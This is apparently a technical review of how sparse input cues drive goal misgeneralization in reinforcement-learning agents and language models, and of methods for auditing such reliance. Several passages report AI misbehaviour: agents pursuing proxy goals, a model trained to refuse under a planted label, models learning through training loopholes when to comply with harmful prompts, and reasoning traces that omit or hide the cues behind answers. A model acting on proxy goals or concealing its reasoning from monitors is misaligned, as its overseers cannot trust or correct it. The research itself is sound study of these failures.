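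A real agent also has to respond to obstacles, so its subset on a training frame would probably include part of an enemy or a ledge, or some scattered pixels. Finding the coin in the subset wouldn't prove that the agent seeks coins. An agent that has only learned to run right might become more confident in that action when a coin appears on the right, because every coin in training was there. A subset without the coin wouldn't reveal the agent's goal either, since an agent that seeks coins would also run right when it couldn't see one.

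Langosco and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with gradient-based maps of the critic's output, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps alone would have suggested that the agent was seeking the wall, but it ran through the wall.

### Proxies that people can name

The main objection to linking sparse cues with the pursuit of wrong goals is that the known proxies make sense to people, such as the right end of a level, the corner of a maze, a supply of keys and the path of a partner. This is plausibly because a cue has to keep pointing towards the same thing to lead an agent through hundreds of steps in unfamiliar levels. A few odd pixels that change one action are more likely to cause a brief mistake, which the agent may correct on the next frame.

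Shah and colleagues count the Stanford skin-cancer classifier as an example of goal misgeneralization, with "detect rulers" as its goal. This is hard to justify, because by their own criteria a model should do nearly as well as possible at the goal they attribute to it, and nobody has shown that this classifier detects rulers well.

But the known proxies are a biased sample. Researchers designed many of the examples, usually around a proxy they could name beforehand. If an agent followed a cue that nobody recognized, observers might well conclude that it was acting at random.

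A maze experiment comes close to such a case. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for color over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced an apparent preference for shape in similar agents to the arbitrary color channel through which an agent detected its goal. People don't perceive an image's red, green and blue channels separately, so they are unlikely to guess this cue. The paper also found that agents that differed only in their random seed could do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in new mazes.

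Defenders of the link can reply that sparse cues and wrong goals both arise when the training data leave the intended rule undetermined, the problem of underspecification. An example from Shah and colleagues' appendix shows how this works. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices by giving each flight the score

$$\theta_1 \cdot \text{cost} + \theta_2 \cdot \text{stops} + \theta_3 \cdot \text{night}$$

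where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns 1, −5 and 2 instead. The first three rows of the table are options that Alice chose between in the past, and the last two are new ones added here for illustration.

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, nonstop, night | −10 | 9 |
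| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 4, nonstop, day | −4 | 4 |
| New: cost 8, nonstop, night | −11 | 10 |

The assistant would pick the first of the old flights under either set of weights, so that choice doesn't show which set it uses. Given the new flights, it books the expensive night flight. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if a training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in other environments.

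The reply is convincing, but it supports only the claim that the two failures share an origin, not that sparse cues cause agents to pursue wrong goals. The flight assistant uses every feature, and all of them are meaningful, but it has two of the signs wrong. The CIFAR-10 networks responded to sparse pixels without pursuing any goal.

Calling the goal "undetermined" is also too strong in some cases. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes in which it earned reward for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. It had never earned a reward for picking up a shield, so the training data did distinguish the two goals, but too weakly.

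### Inside agents that solve mazes

Interpretability studies can test the second premise more directly than masking, because they change a network's internal signals without changing the picture. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese always in the top-right region. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tested it on 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner.

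The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so it hadn't simply learned to go to the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps needed to get there. The researchers conclude that the agent had at least two goals and that the layout affected which one it pursued.

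About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the signals in these channels with signals from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most probable action at the decisive fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11% of cases. Raising one of the 32,768 signals at that layer often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, though moving the real cheese worked better.

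This is good evidence that the agent depended on the cheese, which was the intended goal. The study didn't find the circuits behind the preference for the corner, so the proxy remains unexplained. *Understanding RL Vision* made a similar check on a CoinRun agent by editing it and seeing which hazards then made it fail.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and color. In a later stage, they trained some of these agents to reach a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. To check whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ as $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the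 remaining pairs.

The agents' choices were therefore quite consistent, although training had never required a choice between two goals. Shape usually influenced their choices more than color did. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second. A feature shared by both goals also suppressed learning about the new goal's other feature, much as the strong cue did in the two-feature classifier. This supports the idea that cues compete to become goals. But the experiment varied only shape and color, so it couldn't have revealed a goal based on a feature people have no name for.

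### Language models that follow the wrong cue

In 2022, Shah and colleagues found an early case that required no further training. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions with two unknowns each. In each one, the computer asked for both values before answering. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" It had evidently learned to ask at least one question first, although the prompt said to give the answer once all the values were known.

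In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose failures depend on a label with no bearing on the task. They first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters who answer multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly if the prompt begins "Distribution: A" and refuses if it begins "Distribution: B". Bob does the opposite. After training on equal numbers of examples from both, the model was 40% accurate with either label. They then used reinforcement learning on prompts with label A only, rewarding correct answers. On the same questions, accuracy rose to 63% with label A and fell to zero with label B.

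A simple model explains the result. Suppose the model plays character $i$ with probability $w_i = e^{\eta_i} / \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, and that this character earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training prompts. Following the gradient of the average reward, $\bar r = \sum_i w_i r_i$, changes each $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

On label A, Alice earns more than the average and Bob earns nothing, so Alice takes over. Her behavior on label B doesn't appear in the equation, so training doesn't correct it.

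Refusing is a fairly simple goal, but the researchers also tried a version in which the unhelpful character gives the letter after the correct one. This takes competence, since the model has to know the right answer to choose the letter after it. Training on one label again lowered accuracy on the other. So a small cue that gives a person no reason to answer differently can control a coherent policy. However, the researchers planted both the cue and the policies, and they say that natural failures may not look much like this.

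Less contrived examples are harder to classify. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that received harmful and harmless prompts in different writing styles and learned to use the style to decide when to comply. But the researchers had built loopholes into the training, so a flawed reward may be the better explanation. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralization alongside emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes a model misbehave broadly. Some of that fine-tuning uses harmful advice, in which case the training signal itself is wrong.

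In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, on navigating text-based grids. They argue that behavior alone can't establish an agent's goal, partly because an agent may fail for lack of ability. So they also decoded the model's internal signals, and found a rough map of the grid that included the agent's position and the goal's.

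In one test, the grid contained a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Keys usually matter in such games, so the model may have learned to collect them, but the experiment can't show where the tendency came from. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so the key was more a distraction than a rival goal.

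## Detecting reliance on sparse cues in language models

In most experiments on spurious cues, researchers knew which cue to look for because they had planted it or already suspected it. Someone auditing a language model in use may have only an odd-looking answer and no particular cue in mind. They can start by searching for the smallest part of the prompt that still produces the answer, then judge whether that part is a good reason for it.

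Suppose a 200-token hospital note mentions drinking but not drug use, and a model reading it reports current drug use. Sakib and colleagues often found this error. To check whether a few tokens caused it, an auditor has to choose which decision to preserve, what threshold to use, how to mask tokens, how to search, how to judge what remains, and which baselines to compare it with. A poor choice on any of these can produce a false alarm or hide a real cue.

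### The decision and the threshold

The decision should be simple because a program has to check it thousands of times. Here it could be the model's choice among "current", "past" and "none", with confidence defined as the probability of "current" after rescaling the three probabilities to sum to 1. Rescaling hides how much probability has gone to other words, so the auditor should also require the three options to hold most of the total probability before rescaling. Otherwise, the search may end on a fragment for which the model wouldn't normally give any of the three answers.

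The auditor also has to keep the search from deleting the question, since without it the model may be left with a different task. In tasks with a question and a document, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* masks only the document.

A threshold just below the model's original confidence tends to give large subsets, because even a small drop in confidence rules a subset out. If "current" only has to remain the top answer, the subset may be tiny, but the model may be barely confident in that answer. The auditor should fix the threshold before searching and report subset sizes at two or three values. The auditor should also try the prompt with the whole note masked, in case current drug use is the model's default answer.

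### Ways of masking tokens

| Method | What the model receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The remaining tokens, closed up | Neighbours form a new phrase and later tokens change position |
| Padding | The full length, with masked tokens hidden from attention | It requires access to the model's internals |
| Neutral replacement | A placeholder in each gap | The placeholder may itself favour an answer |
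| Zero vectors | A vector of zeros for each masked token | Such vectors may be unlike anything in training |
| Resampling | Plausible words chosen by another model | The new words may restore the cue or add another |

Deletion is the easiest way to test whether a model relies on a cue, but deleting "no" from "no drug use" leaves "drug use", which is evidence for the answer under investigation. Replacing "no" with a placeholder at least leaves a visible gap. *COFT* (2026) replaces each removed token with one placeholder, so the rest of the text keeps its position.

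The out-of-distribution study compared the five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models fine-tuned as classifiers. The researchers masked a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest when tokens were hidden from attention or replaced with the models' own mask token. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse in one comparison, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse in another, and resampling was regularly more than 10 points below the best method. The researchers used accuracy to judge how unfamiliar the masked text was to the model. This is a little unfair to resampling, because a fluent replacement can contain evidence for a different label, and the model may be right to respond to it.

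BERT and RoBERTa learned their mask token in pre-training, but models that generate text from left to right generally have no such token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) therefore seems too optimistic when it recommends a mask token as a replacement that introduces nothing unfamiliar. Even BERT may handle its mask token badly after fine-tuning. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues usually located known cues in BERT more precisely when they masked with the unknown-word token instead. They suggest that this is because fine-tuning uses the unknown-word token but not the mask token.

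An auditor can check whether masking by itself pushes the model towards one answer. Let $p(c)$ be the share of intact prompts that get answer $c$, and $q(c)$ the share after random masking. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the shift as

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q(c) \ln \frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

Sridhar and colleagues replaced words in medical exam questions with a placeholder and gave the masked questions to Llama-3.1-8B. Even after fine-tuning on masked questions, the model's answers had a shift of 0.17 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another. For comparison, the shift is 0.19 if two answers are equally common on intact prompts but split 80–20 after masking.

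They propose a linear adjustment of the model's raw scores for each answer, fitted so that the model's answers to masked prompts match its answers to the intact ones. This takes less compute than retraining and often worked better. However, it can only undo a general bias towards some answers. If a particular arrangement of placeholders happens to favour "current", the adjustment won't remove that effect.

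Auditors who can retrain the model have the stronger option of adding randomly masked copies of the training examples. In the out-of-distribution study, this improved accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary text by only 0.7 points. But retraining produces a new model, which may not rely on the same cues as the one in use.

### The search and its cost

Full backward selection on a 200-token note takes 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 evaluations. Masking ten tokens per gradient step takes about 20 gradient evaluations, plus up to 20 ordinary evaluations to restore tokens until confidence reaches the threshold. The gradient method requires the model's weights and, as with blocks of pixels, the set of tokens it finds may be slightly larger than necessary.

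An auditor without access to the weights can search by sentence first. If the note has ten sentences, backward selection over sentences takes 55 evaluations. If two sentences with a total of 40 tokens survive, searching those tokens takes another 820. The total of 875 is far fewer than a token-by-token search of the whole note would take, but only when the evidence is concentrated in a few sentences. If the cue were one word in each of eight sentences, the first round would keep all eight.

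### Judging what remains

Suppose the search leaves "drinks wine weekends". A reader with only these words can't tell whether the patient uses drugs, so the model's confidence isn't justified. Judges should receive the remaining words and the question but not the model's answer, because people can easily think of reasons for an answer they already know. They also need the option "can't tell". Otherwise their guesses will sometimes match the model's answer and make a meaningless fragment look like good evidence.

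Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but it may have learned the same association between drinking and drug use and approve the fragment for that reason. The auditor can first test the judge on fragments that people have already assessed.

### Baselines for the search

A single random subset of the same length is too easy a baseline to beat, because the search picks the best of thousands of subsets. The random baseline should have as many tries. The out-of-distribution study made this comparison, allowing each method about 1,000 passes through the model. The table shows how many percentage points of confidence BERT lost on SNLI, the entailment dataset, when it was given only 5% to 50% of the tokens. The second column of figures is for models also trained on masked text.

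| Method | Standard training | Training with masked text |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Best random subset | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 |

Parallel local search, which repeatedly adjusts ten random subsets, was the best method in the study, but picking the best random subset did almost as well on this dataset. With both methods, confidence rose slightly under standard training but fell by about 15 points after training on masked text. Much of the apparent sufficiency here therefore came from how standard models respond to unfamiliar text. The researchers saw no comparable change in sufficiency on the other datasets, so the problem may be worse for some tasks than for others.

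The auditor should also repeat the search on the same note for the answers "past" and "none", as a text version of the random-label control for images. If "none" has a sufficient subset as small as the one for "current", finding "drinks wine weekends" is weak evidence that drinking led to the answer.

### Free text, long prompts and models behind an API

Preserving a whole free-text response is harder than preserving a choice among three words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt token by how much its inclusion raises the probability of the full response. This method avoids having to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. But a token that affects only the tone could score as high as one that changes the conclusion, because both affect the probability of the exact wording.

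If the auditor cares about one part of the response, such as a recommendation to refer the patient to an addiction clinic, it makes more sense to sample several responses and count how many contain it. The count varies by chance, so with 20 samples and a 90% threshold, a fragment that produces the recommendation 75% of the time will still pass in about 9% of tests. A search that tries thousands of fragments will keep some that passed by chance, so the final fragment needs to be tested again on new samples.

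Alfageeh and colleagues took such a precaution by requiring a repeat run before accepting a deletion. Even so, when they ran each model's final prompt ten more times at temperature 0, only four of the six models reproduced the original output every time.

Sampling also multiplies the number of responses needed. At 20 responses per evaluation, full backward selection on the hospital note would take 402,000 responses. For models available only through an API, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a less demanding method, intended for quick visual exploration. The method estimates how sensitive the distribution of outputs is to each input token, because comparing single outputs would confuse the token's effect with random variation. Like other methods that score tokens one at a time, it can miss a cue that has a substitute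 elsewhere in the prompt.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) works with sentences and uses a second model as a stand-in for the closed one. The stand-in may not share the original's quirks, which are what the auditor is looking for, so any sentence it identifies still needs to be tested on the original model.

Token-by-token search is impractical for long prompts. Full backward selection over 100,000 tokens would take about 5 billion evaluations. Dividing the text into 200 passages reduces this to 20,100, and the auditor can then search within the passages that remain. If the weights are available, relevance methods can score every token at once by tracing the output back through the network's layers. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses one such method, AttnLRP, on the long prompts that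 guide language models in designing algorithms. These scores are useful for choosing which passages to test, but they don't establish that any passage is sufficient.

### Changing the cue and nothing else

A necessity test changes only the suspected cue in the full prompt. In the hospital note, the auditor could replace "wine" with "coffee". If the probability of "current" falls from 0.92 to 0.20, the model relied on the mention of wine in this note. For comparison, the auditor could make an equally small edit elsewhere, such as changing the weekday of the appointment, to see how much the probability changes after any edit.

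The edit must leave the correct answer unchanged. Replacing wine with coffee changes a fact about the patient but not whether the note records drug use, so a reliable model should give the same answer to both versions. Software testers call this a metamorphic test, because it checks a relationship between two outputs without needing a list of correct answers. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses importance scores to choose which words to edit, and reports failures in which models relied too heavily on named entities and topic words.

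Moving a cue can be more informative than removing it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies language models used as judges to identify which step caused an AI agent to fail. The test moves a cue to another step while leaving the real error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. It also measures accuracy, because moving a cue can make a judge that depends on it less accurate even if the judge doesn't pick the step the cue moved to.

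Necessity tests can miss redundant cues. If the note mentions both wine and beer, replacing one may leave the answer unchanged, as in the ruler-or-border classifier. A search for several separate sufficient subsets can find both words, and the auditor can then change them together.

Earlier work combined search and editing similarly. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) masks each token in a prompt's worked examples and measures the change in performance, a method that identified planted cue words. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) collects the tokens that matter most to a classifier, then compares datasets and perturbs the tokens to separate spurious ones from genuine ones. The second stage is necessary because importance scores are high both for genuine cues, such as "boring" in a bad review, and for spurious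 ones, such as a name.

### The ERASER scores

*ERASER* (2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. It scores an explanation by its agreement with those passages and by two other measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the confidence a model loses when it sees only the words the explanation selects, and comprehensiveness is the confidence it loses when those words are removed. For an auditor, low agreement with people but good scores on the other two measures would be a warning sign, because the model's answer would then depend on words that people don't consider evidence.

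Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are easy to manipulate, however. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* reports large increases in both without any change to the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. Because selected words, leftover words and full texts look different from one another, a model can be built to make high-confidence predictions on the selected words and low-confidence predictions on the leftover words, regardless of how it handles full texts.

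*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a softer version of masking that zeroes a random part of each token's vector instead of removing the token. To measure sufficiency, this method keeps each number in the vector with probability equal to the token's importance score, so important tokens stay mostly intact and unimportant ones are mostly zeroed. The resulting vectors still differ from those the model received in training, but less than with ordinary masking.

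### Comparing directions inside the model

If the auditor has a suspected cue and access to the model's internals, a probe can test how the model represents it. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal signals. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, trains one probe to recognize the correct label and another to recognize the cue. If their weight vectors are $w_c$ and $w_s$, the entanglement score is

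$$\text{CDRE} = \frac{|w_c \cdot w_s|}{\|w_c\|\,\|w_s\|}$$

The score is 0 if the two directions are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. The idea is that a model may store a cue without using it, and that the cue becomes harmful when its direction lines up with the answer's direction.

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models of about a billion parameters each on film-review sentences, with a planted cue in 99% of the examples. In one version, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Llama's accuracy without the cue fell to 49%, about chance, and CDRE was high in the deeper layers. In another version, sentences began with a speaker label that matched the sentiment. The probe still detected the cue easily, but CDRE stayed low. Singh concludes that the score distinguishes harmful cues from cues that are merely present.

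This conclusion fits Gemma better than Llama, whose results show that a low CDRE doesn't mean a cue is harmless. Llama's accuracy was 30 points lower when the speaker label was missing, twice its loss when a word-overlap cue was missing, even though CDRE was higher for word overlap. In the later training runs with more examples, Llama's CDRE for the speaker label was only 0.007.

Singh also added a penalty for entanglement during training. Accuracy without the usual cue rose by exactly 10.0 points for both models on both capitals and word overlap. Identical gains in four separate comparisons are odd, and each comparison used a single random seed, so the size of the benefit needs replication. The method also can't find unknown cues, because training the probe requires examples labeled for the cue.

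### The smallest set of components

The idea of a minimal sufficient subset also applies to the parts of a model. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, divides a small transformer of the GPT-2 design into 46,080 components, each of which adds something to the score of the next token. He asks how many a single prediction needs, and gets three different medians:

- 53 components supply 90% of the net contribution to the predicted token.
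- Removing the 13 highest contributors is enough to change the prediction.
- Eight components are enough to produce the same token when he sets all the others at that position to zero.

The search for the sufficient set starts with components whose removal changes the prediction. It adds the components that feed them until the model predicts the original token again, then removes any that aren't needed for that prediction. Oskin excluded the 12% of predictions that stayed the same with every component off. On the 115 remaining predictions for which the search succeeded, eight random components never produced the right token, and the eight highest contributors did so only 7% of the time. Across 12 models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, the median set size ranged from 2 to 16 components.

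These sets aren't unique. When Oskin started the search from random components, the new set shared no members with the old one about a fifth of the time. The search also uses the known answer at every step, much as backward selection does with pixels. Running it with other tokens as the target would therefore be another useful control.

Finding a small set of components does not show that a model relies on a sparse cue in the prompt. The components that move information between positions still have normal access to the rest of the text, so eight of them could use information from a whole paragraph. A model might also use thousands of components to respond to one misleading word.

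Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, connect the two levels. They planted actors' names in film reviews and traced GPT-2's reliance on them to a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Their method, Head-based Token Attribution, scores input token $i$ as

$$\sum_{h} A_{h,i}\, D_{h,i}$$

where $h$ runs over the heads that most affect the label, $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to the token, and $D_{h,i}$ is how strongly the information it reads there favours one label. Switching off these heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from misleading names from 30 points to 6. The method has a blind spot, since a model may gather the meaning of a whole sentence at its final full stop, which would then get a high score.

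### Reading the reasoning trace

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, so an auditor can check whether the reasoning mentions the cue. The usual test is to insert a hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and see whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it.

How often a model's reasoning trace states a decision to fit the answer to someone's preference depends on where the preference appears and whether it is explicit. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) measures this in 15 models with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, counting only answers that matched the preference. All 15 models stated the decision more often when the preference was explicit than when it was implied, and more often when it came from the user than from a tool's output. Twelve stated it more often for an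 implied preference from the user than for an explicit one from a tool. This is a concern for agents, which get much of their input from tools.

Reasoning traces are more reliable when the model has to work something out to use the cue. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tests eleven models with hints they have to decode, such as by doing arithmetic. The models tended to write out the decoding even when they could have done it silently, unless told to hide it. But a sparse cue may need no decoding. For example, a model that associates wine with drug use doesn't have to work anything out for the association to affect its answer.

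Even when a model's reasoning honestly mentions a cue, the mention may not show where the model made its decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each reasoning step affects the outcome. When the prompt to Qwen3-1.7B contained a cue, usually no step had much effect, including the steps that mentioned the cue. The cue seems to have determined the answer before the reasoning began. A mention is therefore a good reason to run a necessity test on the cue, but the absence of a mention is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

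### Testing detection methods with planted cues

Nobody knows for certain which natural cues a model relies on, so it is hard to tell whether a detection method has found the right ones. Bastings and colleagues therefore create known cues by adding artificial tokens to copies of some training examples and setting the labels to match, which makes the dataset 20% larger. They then train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.

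Before testing any method, they check that the first model uses the cue. On test examples whose labels depend only on the planted tokens, the first model should be almost always right, while the second should be at chance. In their experiments, the models with the cue had at least 99.7% accuracy, and those without it had 50%.

The table gives the precision of four methods on long film reviews, where precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. The single cue is one token that determines the label, and the paired cue does so only if a second token is also present. BERT is a transformer, and the LSTM is an older design that reads text in sequence.

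| Method | BERT, single | BERT, paired | LSTM, single | LSTM, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Most methods found the single token easily, but all of them did worse on the pair. The size of the gradient worked best for BERT, but for paired cues in the LSTM it did worse than integrated gradients and LIME. A method's success on one model or one simple cue therefore doesn't reliably predict its success on others, and results from BERT may not hold for current language models.

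These figures are detection rates for a cue the auditor knows is there. They don't measure false alarms, which can occur because every ranking has a top token, even when the model has no spurious cue. Eshuijs and colleagues come closer to measuring them by comparing the scores of planted names with those of random names in the same positions across 1,000 reviews. Their method and LIME separated the two groups about equally well by AUC, and both did better than integrated gradients. Their method left a wider gap between the groups, which makes it easier to set a cut-off from a few examples. It also needed one pass through the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. They didn't fix a cut-off, so this comparison doesn't give a single false-alarm rate either.

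The false positive rate matters because most tokens in a prompt are not cues. Suppose a method flags 95% of real cues and 5% of other tokens. In a 200-token prompt with one real cue, it will flag about ten tokens that are not cues.

The complete procedure needs the same kind of test. An auditor could fine-tune two copies of a model, one with a planted cue and one without, and run every step, including the judge, on both. The share of answers that the procedure wrongly flags in the clean copy would be its false-alarm rate. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a current language model.
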